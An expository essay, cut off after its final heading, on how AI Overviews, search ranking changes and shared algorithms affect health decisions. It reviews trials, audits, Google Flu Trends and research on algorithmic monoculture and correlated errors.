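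One group saw ordinary search results, and 65.9% of its members answered the treatment question correctly. A second group saw the same kind of results below an AI overview, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer whenever someone searched for the question directly. Only 43.2% of this group answered correctly. Both groups were about equally confident, rating their certainty at 5.3 out of 7, so the second group had little reason to check further.

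The 23-point fall was about twice as large as the fall in Pogacar's study when the top two links on a mostly correct page were wrong. The people and the answer options differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. But a wrong summary could plausibly do more damage than a wrong link, because people who see a summary are less likely to open a page. In the trial, 64% of those who saw an overview opened at least one page, compared with 85% of those who saw ordinary results. Across both groups, people who opened a page were right 62% of the time, and those who did not were right 40% of the time. When fewer people read different pages, their mistakes probably also become more correlated.

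The third group saw the same misleading overview next to a chatbot that would not answer the question but taught people how to check sources. The group's accuracy was 52.2%, too close to the other groups' to show whether the chatbot helped. People spent about three minutes talking to it, and one told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Only 42% went on to open a search result.

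Because no group saw a correct overview, this trial measured only the harm from a wrong AI answer. It did not measure the overall effect of replacing links with AI, whose answers are right more often than not. In *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025), search engines answered 50% to 70% of 150 questions correctly and language models about 80%. Newer models have appeared since.

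If one overview in five is wrong and each wrong one lowers accuracy by 23 points, people are better off on average as long as each correct one raises accuracy by more than about 6 points. A correct overview could easily do that, since many people open no links. The errors would still be shared, because most people who ask a question with a wrong overview would read the same mistake.

Judging whether a treatment works is also easier than deciding what to do about a symptom. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people read descriptions of symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and looking after themselves. Those who used ChatGPT were right 54.8% of the time before using it and 54.2% afterwards. Among those who used Ada, an app designed to assess symptoms, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. No group used a search engine, and the illnesses were imaginary,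 as in the Oxford trial *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Although the average did not change, people became more cautious after using ChatGPT. The share of self-care cases they judged correctly fell from 16% to 8%, whereas with Ada it rose from 13% to 37%. People also recognised more emergencies after using ChatGPT, though that increase could be due to chance. Across millions of users, even slightly more caution would mean many more unnecessary appointments.

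## Google's changes to health search, from Flu Trends to AI Overviews

The search experiments altered a page of results for at most a few hundred people. Google constantly changes the real results for billions, and its search blog reported 86 changes in June and July 2012. A changed results page may still give correct advice, and people may not follow advice that is wrong. There is plenty of evidence that Google's pages changed and some that they gave wrong answers, but very little about what people did as a result.

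### Google Flu Trends and the searches it counted

Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches. The official measure, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and it usually came out about two weeks late. Google's engineers chose about 45 of 50 million search terms because their popularity had risen and fallen with the official figure. The larger these terms' share of a week's searches, the more flu the model estimated.

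Google compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 official data points, so some terms were bound to fit by coincidence. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is also a winter activity. Flu Trends then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season, and Google revised the model. From August 2011, the new version overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. It was more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and early in 2013 its estimate was more than double the official figure.

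In March 2014 the social scientist David Lazer and his colleagues argued that Google had partly caused these errors by changing its search page. In Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, Lazer explains that someone who searches for "flu symptoms" may get a prompt to search for "flu vaccines". Google added more of these suggestions in June 2011. In February 2012 it began to list possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as fever or a cough, which may have led some of them to look up how flu differs from a cold. Flu Trends assumed that a given amount of illness always produced about the same number of searches. If every 100 flu searches led to 50 more through suggestions, its estimate would be roughly 50% too high.

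The long run of overestimates began two months after the first change, which fits this explanation. The model's errors also closely tracked searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold, which the new features would have encouraged. Alarming news coverage, the usual explanation, could account for one winter of overestimates but hardly for two years of them.

Still, the evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the terms it counted, so Lazer's team could not check whether they included the suggested searches. Nobody outside Google could compare users who saw the suggestions with users who did not, and a model built partly on coincidences might have failed anyway. The team's follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, attributes the errors "likely, at least in part" to changes in the search algorithm, but also blames the engineers for ignoring earlier CDC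 figures. A forecast based on those figures and the time of year had an average error more than a third smaller than Flu Trends did, and combining that forecast with Flu Trends data reduced the error to less than half that of Flu Trends alone. Google could therefore have corrected much of the error, whatever its cause.

Even if Lazer's team was right, people changed only what they typed. If the additional searches had sent proportionately more people to the doctor with flu-like symptoms, the official figure would have risen too, and the gap would have been smaller. Anyone who uses a company's search or chatbot logs to track health behaviour risks the same mistake, because the effect of a page redesign can look like a change in the public's health.

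### The August 2018 ranking update

On 1 August 2018 Google began to reorder its search results in every country and language, and finished within about a week. Search Engine Land's *Google's Aug. 1 core algorithm update* reports that Google described the change as one of several broad updates it makes each year and would not say how many results were affected. People in the search business named it the "Medic Update" because many of the sites whose rankings changed gave health advice. Google would not confirm that the update focused on health. Data from Moz, a company that tracks rankings, showed the most movement in health on the first day but unusual movement in every other category too.

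A site's ranking matters because few people look far down the page. According to the review *Brave New Healthcare*, 28.5% of Google searchers click the first result and only 2.5% click the tenth. Tracking companies combine a site's positions for many search terms into a visibility score. SISTRIX's *Google's August algorithm update strengthens as roll-out continues* compares British scores on 3 and 6 August.

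| Site | What it is | Change in visibility |
|---|---|---|
| drugs.com | Information on medicines | +15% |
| diabetes.org.uk | The charity Diabetes UK | +13% |
| wales.nhs.uk | The health service in Wales | −18% |
| draxe.com | Natural remedies and diets | −21% |
| diabetes.co.uk | A diabetes community unconnected with the charity | −23% |
| patient.info | Health leaflets for the public | −27% |
| prevention.com | A health magazine | −28% |

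In its guidelines for the people who rate its search results, Google calls for medical advice from authors with suitable expertise. That standard fits draxe.com's drop in search visibility but not the Welsh health service's. SISTRIX noticed that some of the Welsh pages also appeared on the main NHS site, so readers may have found the same advice there. A site's visibility can therefore change a lot while the advice people see stays almost the same.

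The losses appear to have lasted in other countries. In *Google Medical Update*, Strzelecki (2020) tracked the estimated traffic from Google to 21 health sites in ten European countries. With each site's traffic two days before the update set to 100, the median was 70 in January 2019, 52 in June and 58 in November. But he found the sites by searching for "google medical update" on each country's web addresses, which tends to turn up sites that people were already discussing because they had lost traffic, so the figures cannot show what happened to health sites in general. Google also made other broad updates during those 16 months, which may have caused the later falls.

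Neither Strzelecki nor the tracking companies looked at health decisions, and no one appears to have done so since. Google changed the results for everyone at once, so there was no unaffected comparison group like the English mothers who lived far from a telephone exchange. Researchers might still have made a rough comparison between countries. By January 2019, a Spanish fertility site in Strzelecki's sample had lost 91% of its estimated search traffic, while a Romanian health site had gained 69%. Researchers could have checked whether clinic visits or drug sales in the two countries diverged in the same months, though they would also have needed to know which sites readers used instead and what those sites recommended.

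### One written answer above the links

The 2018 update changed the order of the links. In May 2024 Google began putting its own answer, called an AI Overview, above them in the United States. The system retrieves web pages related to the search, and Google's language model, Gemini, writes a short answer that is meant to draw on those pages and links to some of them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, does not confine Gemini to the retrieved pages. Gemini can also draw on what it learned in training, so it can write a sentence that none of the pages supports.

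AI Overviews now reach more people than any chatbot. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May across all subjects. Health searches produce overviews very often. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025 and got a visible overview for 84% of them. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got one for 96.4% of about 3,600 health questions. Their questions were longer and more varied, so the difference between the two rates isn't a reliable measure of growth.

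With a ranked list, readers choose between sources themselves. Someone who scans ten links can see who published each page and may notice that a hospital and a supplement seller disagree. The overviews that Agnoli's team collected averaged about 280 words, and those with citations drew on eight or nine pages. Gemini resolves or omits any disagreement between those pages before the reader sees the text.

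Hu and colleagues could see some of these hidden disagreements on 322 result pages where Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet, an older kind of box that quotes a passage from a single website. The two conflicted on 32% of these pages. Often the boxes gave different numbers, for example for how long baby acne lasts, or attached different conditions to the same advice. Few of the conflicts were direct contradictions, such as "safe" against "unsafe". A parent who noticed a conflict would have had a reason to look further, but only about a fifth of the searches produced both boxes. On the other pages with an overview, a parent would have had to read the links below to find a different answer.

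Agnoli's team cites a Pew Research Center analysis which found that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears. The trial of misleading overviews found the same pattern. The ranked results still offer other opinions on the same page, but Google has made it easier to stop before reaching them.

### The Guardian's investigation

At the start of January 2026, The Guardian published an investigation into Google's AI Overviews on health. Its reporters ran a range of searches and showed the answers to charities and medical experts. The most serious example in The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) was an overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that specialists called this the opposite of standard advice.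 The disease makes it hard to digest food and keep weight on, and patients who become too weak may be unable to have chemotherapy or surgery. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK told the newspaper that the advice was "completely incorrect", according to Search Engine Journal.

Another search was for the normal range of liver blood tests. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* describes the overview as a mass of numbers with little context and no allowance for the patient's sex, age, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with serious liver disease could compare their test result with the wrong range, think it was normal and skip a follow-up appointment. A third overview listed the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. A woman who believed this might ignore symptoms because her last Pap test was clear.

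The Eve Appeal, a charity for gynaecological cancers, also noticed that repeating the same search produced different summaries drawn from different sources, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026). So two people with the same question may not read the same mistake, and their errors are less correlated than they would be if Google stored one fixed answer. Location seems to matter less. Hu and colleagues searched from five locations and found no significant differences in the overviews' content.

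Google replied that the vast majority of its overviews were factual and helpful, and that many of the newspaper's examples came from "incomplete screenshots". It also said the overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. The newspaper's examples do not give an error rate, because reporters look for failures and the coverage does not give the number of searches they ran. The comparison with snippets is less reassuring, since the two kinds of answer conflicted on a third of the pages where Hu's team could compare them.

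Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that Google had removed some of the overviews within ten days. Google already had a way to withhold answers. In April 2025, Hu and colleagues had found 157 overviews that were present in the code of result pages but not displayed, about one in nine of those Google had generated. These hidden overviews were less relevant than the displayed ones and conflicted with snippets more often, and many contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion content. The filter evidently caught some kinds of bad answer but missed the liver ranges, which look like ordinary medical information.

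The removal helped only people who searched afterwards. The NHS could use its stored heart-risk scores to identify affected patients, but Google had no record of which readers had missed a liver appointment.

Google had said that overviews would tell people when to seek expert advice, but the newspaper later accused it of playing down the warning that the answer might be wrong (Gregory, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*). Only 11% of overviews in Hu's audit suggested consulting a health professional, but that figure is hard to judge because many questions about babies don't need a doctor. In the Agnoli audit, 95% of the overviews answering questions that described a possible emergency gave suitably urgent advice to seek care.

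### How often overviews are wrong

Agnoli and colleagues report error rates, which the newspaper could not. They took their questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote a marking scheme for each question. An answer might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1, an AI model, marked the answers. In an earlier check, it had agreed with physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with one another.

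The overviews earned 38% of the available points. They lost points mostly for omissions, partly because the physicians had written the marking schemes with longer chatbot answers in mind. Outright errors matter more here, and the audit measured them in two ways. Of the 861 overviews whose scheme included a general check for factual errors, 93% passed. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22% of those overviews made at least one, which is about 460 overviews, or 13% of all those marked. The general check evidently missed many errors that physicians who knew the topic had foreseen.

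The team also tested whether the cited pages supported what the overviews said. Its software judged that they did for 47.1% of the statements it could check. When two people checked 100 statements by hand, the software turned out to be too strict: it recognised 76.1% of the supported statements and 90.9% of the unsupported ones. Correcting for both kinds of mistake gives

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

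so the cited pages supported about 57% of the statements, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 69%. In one case a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Studies of general searches found better support. In one of them only 11% of claims lacked it, though its questions were simpler and it used a different AI model as the judge.

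AI Overviews whose statements were well supported by their sources were no more accurate than the rest, and those without citations scored about as well as those with them. This may be because Gemini relies mostly on what it learned in training, or because it writes the answer first and then looks for matching pages. Either way, links are a poor sign that an answer is right. Opening them can still help readers, who may find that a cited page doesn't contain the advice in the overview.

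The overviews' sources also differed from those in the ranked results. Fewer than half of the top five links appeared among the overview's citations. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, accounted for 8.0% of the ranked links but only 4.7% of the citations, while the commercial publisher WebMD accounted for 1.4% of the links and 2.0% of the citations. On average, the cited pages did slightly worse on measures such as disclosing conflicts of interest and showing a date. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the team compared all of an overview's sources with only the five highest-ranked links.

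The audit did not score those ranked links against the physicians' marking schemes, so it cannot show whether overviews give people worse information than the links they used to rely on. In the earlier comparison, language models answered more questions correctly than search engines did.

### Whether anyone acted on the answers

None of these audits followed the people who read the answers. The closest evidence in them is a 2024 survey, cited by Hu and colleagues, in which 85% of pregnant women had used Google for information about pregnancy. More than 80% said that what they found online had a medium to very high influence on their decisions, and only 42% had checked it with their doctor. These figures are self-reported and cover everything the women read online, not just overviews.

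Unless someone measures what people do after reading a wrong answer, the harm from a known error could be small or large. Suppose that 100,000 people a month look up their liver results, and that for 5,000 of them a wrong range makes an abnormal result look normal. If 1% of those 5,000 skip a follow-up appointment because of it, the error affects 50 people a month. If 20% do, it affects 1,000. An audit of the answers can improve the estimate of 5,000 but not the estimate of how many skip the appointment, which depends on whether a doctor has already called them about the result, how ill they feel and whether they search again.

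Google could measure how overviews affect behaviour by withholding them from a random group of users. Outside researchers have a weaker option, which they did not have with the 2018 update. Overviews started in the United States and reached more than 200 countries by mid-2025, so researchers could compare how doctor visits or prescriptions changed in countries that got them at different times, as the broadband studies did with internet access. The main difficulty would be that people were taking up chatbots in the same months, often to ask the same health questions.

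## The theory of algorithmic monoculture and its limits in health

Few studies have followed people who act on shared AI advice, but researchers have worked out in theory when relying on one algorithm for many decisions is risky. Most of this work concerns hiring, because many employers buy applicant-screening software from the same few companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, applies the same worry to health care and warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every service built on it. But patients do not compete for advice the way applicants compete for jobs, so some of the theory's results do not apply to them.

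### How a more accurate algorithm can leave two firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even in normal times, and even if it is more accurate than the judgements it replaces. The usual warning about monoculture comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field grows the same crop. By that reasoning, a shared algorithm would do well in normal times and fail badly in a crisis.

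In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Neither firm can see a candidate's true value, so each relies on an imperfect ranking. The ranking comes either from the firm's own recruiter, whose mistakes are independent of the other recruiter's, or from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate in its ranking, and the second takes the highest remaining candidate in its own.

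Suppose there are three candidates. Alice would earn either firm £100,000 a year, Ben £50,000 and Cara nothing. The Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors, divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. If the factor is 2 for the recruiters and 2.15 for the algorithm, each recruiter puts Alice first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. Averaging over all possible rankings and both hiring orders gives each firm's expected gain.

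| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | £62,100 | £61,500 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | £63,600 | £61,700 |

Each firm earns more by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore choose it and earn £61,700, although they would have earned £62,100 if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

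The loss comes from the second hire, because when both firms use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list and learns nothing new about the candidates. If the algorithm wrongly puts Alice last, which happens 12.9% of the time, neither firm hires her. With separate recruiters, Alice goes unhired only if both misjudge her, which happens 11.6% of the time, even though each recruiter is less accurate than the algorithm.

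In this example the loss is under 1%, and it occurs only when the algorithm puts Alice first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, the firms would not both choose the algorithm, and above it, both would gain by sharing it. The losses in the published examples are also small. In one, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Larger losses are possible when some workers cost more than they produce, and Kleinberg and Raghavan describe cases in which the shared algorithm turns an overall gain into a loss.

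Their proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Otherwise, a fresh ranking would not help the second firm. The second firm must also do better when the first firm ranks less accurately, because better candidates are then left to hire. The Mallows model always meets both conditions. In another standard model of ranking errors, a fresh ranking is no better than the next name on the old one, and sharing a ranking does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare.

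### When every system fails the same person

Kleinberg and Raghavan measured the loss to firms, but an applicant mainly wants at least one firm to say yes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the same person getting the same bad result from every system they turn to. They measure it with a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (share expected if the systems failed independently)

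If three systems each fail 10% of people, independence predicts that all three will fail 0.1% of people. If they actually fail 2%, H is 20. For two advisers with the same error rate p, the ratio follows from the error correlation ρ:

H = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

In the earlier example of a second opinion, with p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, H is about 11.

Bommasani's team suspected that systems fail the same people because developers build them from the same parts. To test this, they trained sets of simple models on loan and census data. In some sets, all the models learned from exactly the same people's records, while in others each model learned from different people's records in the same dataset. Using the same people generally raised H but hardly changed the average error rate, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Building on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects.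 In one test with photographs, models trained from scratch failed together more often than models built on a shared pre-trained model.

Commercial systems show the same pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined nine systems that recognised spoken commands, facial expressions or the tone of a text. In one test of spoken commands, three companies' systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on 2.7% of the recordings. They failed together on 12.9%, which makes H nearly 5.

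Improving one system did little to help the people whom every system failed. When one company's system improved, an average of only 10% of its corrections were in cases that both competitors also got wrong, though these cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. One Amazon update fixed 78 errors that the other two systems shared, but introduced 78 new ones. These tests ran from 2020 to 2022 on systems far simpler than today's chatbots, so the numbers are out of date.

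The team also studied 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be cancerous or harmless. Two AI models, published in 2017 and 2020, and two dermatologists had judged each photograph. The two models misjudged the same photographs more often than chance would predict, and the two dermatologists did so even more. But the models' shared errors depended on skin colour. On the darkest skin, the models were both wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than chance would predict, while on the lightest skin they were both wrong 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' shared errors did not differ significantly by skin colour. A second AI opinion would therefore have protected patients with dark skin less than those with light skin, although two models and two dermatologists are too few to represent AI models or dermatologists in general.

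The largest body of evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about four million applications that a single vendor, pymetrics, screened between 2018 and 2022 using applicants' results in online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than chance would predict. To bring this risk below 0.1%, an applicant would need 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Yet when the researchers ran every applicant through every model, each person passed at least one. The vendor's models differed enough to give everyone a chance somewhere, but many people never applied for a position whose model would have recommended them. Language models may behave similarly. In a hiring simulation, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)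 found that far more applicants were rejected by every firm when all firms used the same model than when they used different models from one company.

### Hard cases or shared flaws

A high H does not prove that systems share a flaw, because some cases are hard for every system. Suppose two systems make no mistakes on the easy half of a test and each get 40% of the hard half wrong, independently of each other. Each is wrong on 20% of the whole test, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 8% and H is 2, although only the difficulty of the questions connects their errors.

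In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted two large sets of language-model test results for question difficulty. Much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own errors, so a flaw shared by every model would make the affected questions look hard and would go undetected. OpenAI's models seemed to make unrelated errors when analysed alone, but the excess agreement among them returned once the researchers added other companies' models to the comparison.

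Toups and colleagues deliberately left difficulty out of their measure because what is hard for a machine may be easy for a person. They found some facial expressions that nearly all human judges read the same way but every system got wrong. But in the skin images, the two models showed no excess agreement on lesions that both dermatologists judged correctly, which suggests that difficulty explains much of the result there.

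A patient whose mole is misdiagnosed suffers the same harm whether a photograph of it would mislead anyone or only AI models, but the remedy differs. The patient needs a biopsy in the first case, while a dermatologist's opinion may be enough in the second.

### Why a shared algorithm need not leave more people jobless

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) begins with the most common objection, that a shared algorithm can shut some people out of work altogether. They reply that an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate goes without a job however the firms choose.

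They check this by counting, assuming every ranking is equally likely. A shared algorithm can rank Alice, Ben and Cara in six ways, and Cara comes last in two of them, so she has a one in three chance of going unhired. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and Cara goes unhired in 12, also one in three. The objection seems right because people imagine that each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed mark. Separate algorithms would lead to more hires under that rule, but only because the rule creates more jobs.

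This reply does not fully answer the pymetrics findings. Those models could recommend any number of applicants, and recruiters probably never read the applications of people who weren't recommended. Hedden and Raghavan think that passing such a screen is worth little to someone who still doesn't get a job. That is reasonable if the job is the only benefit, but as they acknowledge, an interview can also give someone practice or encouragement.

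A shared algorithm might still exclude a whole racial group, because one algorithm is more likely to have an extreme bias than 90 different algorithms are to share it. But separate algorithms can also exclude people whom none of them ranks last. If every firm ranks Dan second, behind a different favourite, nobody hires him. So the biases involved determine which system excludes more members of a group. A single algorithm is easier to check for discrimination.

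Variety does not guarantee that different people lose out each year either. Suppose two firms each hire one person. If one ranks the candidates Alice, Ben, Cara and the other ranks them Cara, Ben, Alice, neither hires Ben. If both reverse their rankings the next year, they still don't hire him.

Hedden and Raghavan also consider how much control applicants have over their results. A single algorithm gives applicants one target, so they may learn to raise their score without becoming better workers. With many algorithms, applicants can still game one firm's test, and those with the time and money to apply widely have an advantage. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that these arguments do not clearly favour either system.

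### Lost information and lost exploration

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Many separate judgements contain more information than one. They cite a model by Peng and Garg in which each firm's algorithm makes independent errors. Under certain assumptions about those errors, the market becomes almost certain to hire only the best candidates as the number of firms grows. If the firms all use the same imperfect algorithm, adding more firms doesn't correct its mistakes.

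This advantage shrinks when the separate algorithms make similar mistakes, as they often do if they learn from the same data. Firms can also look for information the shared algorithm lacks, because it would help them find good people their competitors overlook.

A better remedy, in principle, is an ensemble, which combines several models' outputs into one answer. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates and gave each firm a noisy estimate of every candidate's value. An ensemble that averaged all the estimates led to the best hires, followed closely by separate algorithms, with a single ordinary algorithm further behind. The ensemble did better than the separate algorithms because every hiring decision used all the estimates instead of just one. This ensemble is still a monoculture because it gives every firm the same ranking.

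Their other serious concern is a loss of exploration. If everyone chooses what looks best so far, they may never learn that something else is better. Suppose one treatment for back pain helps 60% of people and another helps 50%. If the first few people to try the better treatment happen to get no relief, everyone who sees those results may choose the other one, and no new evidence will correct the mistake. Groups that learn separately are unlikely to all make this mistake. If each of five groups had an independent 20% chance of abandoning the better treatment, all five would do so only about three times in 10,000.

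Hedden and Raghavan proved a general version of this for a choice between two options. In their model, everyone starts with the same early results and picks the option with the better record. In a monoculture, each person sees all the later results, while in a polyculture, people see only those of their own group. Over a long enough period, the combined results are more likely to show which option is better in a polyculture.

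Shared systems do some exploration. Search engines and video services deliberately show some options that look less promising, and some users ignore recommendations. Hiring forces further exploration because two firms cannot employ the same person. Even so, when Hedden and Raghavan simulated repeated hiring from 100 candidates, separate algorithms found better workers than an ordinary shared one and produced more information about who the best candidates were. An ensemble that started with all the firms' information found even better workers and produced about as much information as the separate algorithms.

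An ensemble can be hard to build, however. To combine the views of hundreds of hiring managers, a company would have to ask every manager about every applicant, which would defeat the purpose of automation. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose, but they studied settings with a fixed number of places and left medicine to future work.

### Which arguments apply to health advice

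None of these papers tests its argument on health advice. The idea that their arguments apply there is an inference from how the models work, and the hiring results do not prove it.

Hedden and Raghavan's reply about jobs does not apply to most advice, because the number of correct answers is not fixed. If a firm wrongly rejects Alice, Ben may get the job, but if a chatbot wrongly tells Alice that her chest pain is harmless, nobody else gets better advice as a result. Their example of film awards is closer to health. Every jury can honour the same actor, so juries that use the same ranking exclude more people.

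Suppose a million people each consult three advisers who are wrong 1% of the time. If the advisers' errors are independent, about one person gets three wrong answers. If all three use the same model and always agree, 10,000 people do. Independence protects only people who ask more than once, and it also means that more people hear at least one wrong answer, about 29,700 compared with 10,000 when the advisers agree. Someone who compares the three answers will usually do better with independent advisers, but someone who picks the most comforting answer may do worse.

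The result about two firms does not apply to most health advice either. It depends on competition, because the first firm takes a candidate whom the second might have wanted. If one parent gives a child the right dose of paracetamol, the next parent can do the same, so a more accurate shared adviser improves the average decision. Patients do compete when care is scarce. If a chatbot recommends the same surgeon to every patient, some will wait months while equally good surgeons have free appointments. The argument about fixed places applies here too, since a clinic with 20 appointments sees 20 patients whether it uses one algorithm or several to choose them.

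The case for pooling opinions applies more directly. If three independent advisers are each wrong 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If half of each adviser's errors instead come from a false belief that all three share, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more advisers with the same belief cannot bring this below 5%.

An ensemble of chatbots would be easier to build than one of hiring managers, because a program can send the same question to several models within seconds. The ensemble's value depends on how much the models' mistakes differ. *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven AI systems on real patient cases, found that on 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases most of the systems chose the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have chosen it. Because the cases were unusually hard, such failures should be rarer on everyday questions.

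Even a good ensemble gives everyone the same answer, so its remaining errors are still shared. Like an AI Overview, it can also hide disagreement that would have prompted a patient to see a doctor. A service could avoid this by telling users when its models disagree, for example about whether a symptom is urgent.

The argument about exploration also applies to health, but more to everyday advice than to drugs. Drug companies and universities run randomised trials, which compare treatments deliberately and do not depend on patients getting varied advice. Few trials test how long to rest a sprained ankle or when to call a doctor about a fever, so researchers often have to compare people who happened to do different things. The families who ignored the advice to lay babies on their front made such a comparison possible.

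A chatbot may also learn less from its users than the simulated firms did from one another. In Hedden and Raghavan's model, everyone who shares an algorithm sees how earlier choices turned out. A chatbot usually gets no report of whether a user's ankle healed. Shared advice can then reduce variety without producing the larger pool of results that makes sharing useful.

### How uniform recommendations narrow a search

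A simulation of scientific research shows that exploration can also suffer when people act on good advice. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses drug discovery as its example. A team looking for a treatment must decide, among other things, how to screen molecules, which animal to test them in and how to design the clinical trial, and the best choice in one area can depend on the others.

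The simulation has 100 research teams, each of which makes 20 yes-or-no decisions. In the main version, the value of each decision depends on nine others, and a team has the expertise to change ten decisions by itself. In each round, a team may copy its most successful neighbour, try one change of its own or ask an AI system. The AI covers ten of the 20 decisions and recommends whatever the most successful team has chosen for those ten. A team follows the recommendation only if doing so improves its result.

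The AI reduced the variety of the teams' strategies by 25% on average. That loss was worthwhile when the AI's ten decisions were largely independent of the other ten and the teams used it in moderation. When the two sets of decisions depended heavily on each other, the AI's advice often did not suit a team's other choices. Asking for advice took up rounds in which the team could have tried something new, and with heavy use the teams ended up with worse strategies than they would have found without AI.

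A short test could have missed this harm, because teams with AI improved faster in the first tenth of the simulation, whatever their expertise. Compared with similar teams without AI, those that could change only five decisions on their own kept a small advantage to the end, but those that could change 15 often finished behind. The more expert teams lost more because the AI led them to settle too early, when they could have found good strategies by themselves.

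The researchers then tried two remedies. In the first, the AI picked a strategy at random from those used by the top tenth of teams, which helped only if the problem could be divided neatly. In the second, the AI recommended the single change that would most help each team. This improved results in a much wider range of conditions, and with light use it preserved variety or even increased it slightly.

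Personalised health advice might work similarly, since the right painkiller depends on a patient's kidneys, other medicines and whether she is pregnant. But the simulated AI had perfect information about each team's situation and could predict the exact effect of every change. A version that sometimes made mistakes performed slightly worse. The teams could also recognise bad advice at once, so they lost only a round by following it. A patient may follow bad advice for years without finding out, so the simulation is a poor guide to the size of any harm in health.

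### What retraining can and cannot fix

If shared training data cause shared errors, a developer might try to produce more varied models from the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked when this can produce several accurate models that are unlikely to all be wrong about the same person.

Whether separately trained models fail the same people depends on where the errors come from. Training involves some randomness, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. If one model is wrong about a patient because of an unlucky run, a model from another run may be right. Cohen and colleagues proved that for training methods with a certain kind of stability, the chance that every model fails the same person falls exponentially with the number of runs. But if the data are misleading about that person, most of the models will make the same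 mistake.

Their clearest example is a small group of people who are missing from the data. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a rare reaction to a drug, and a company trains its models on 10,000 randomly chosen patient records. The chance that none of them comes from a person with this reaction is

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 37%

In that case, retraining cannot teach the models about the reaction. The company would need about 46,000 records to bring the chance below 1%. Seeking out patients who had the reaction would probably be cheaper than collecting that many records at random.

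The proof of this limit assumes that every answer in the data is correct. But medical texts can contain an error nobody has noticed, as childcare books did when they recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, and training more models on the same texts would not remove it.

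## Whether different chatbots make the same medical mistakes

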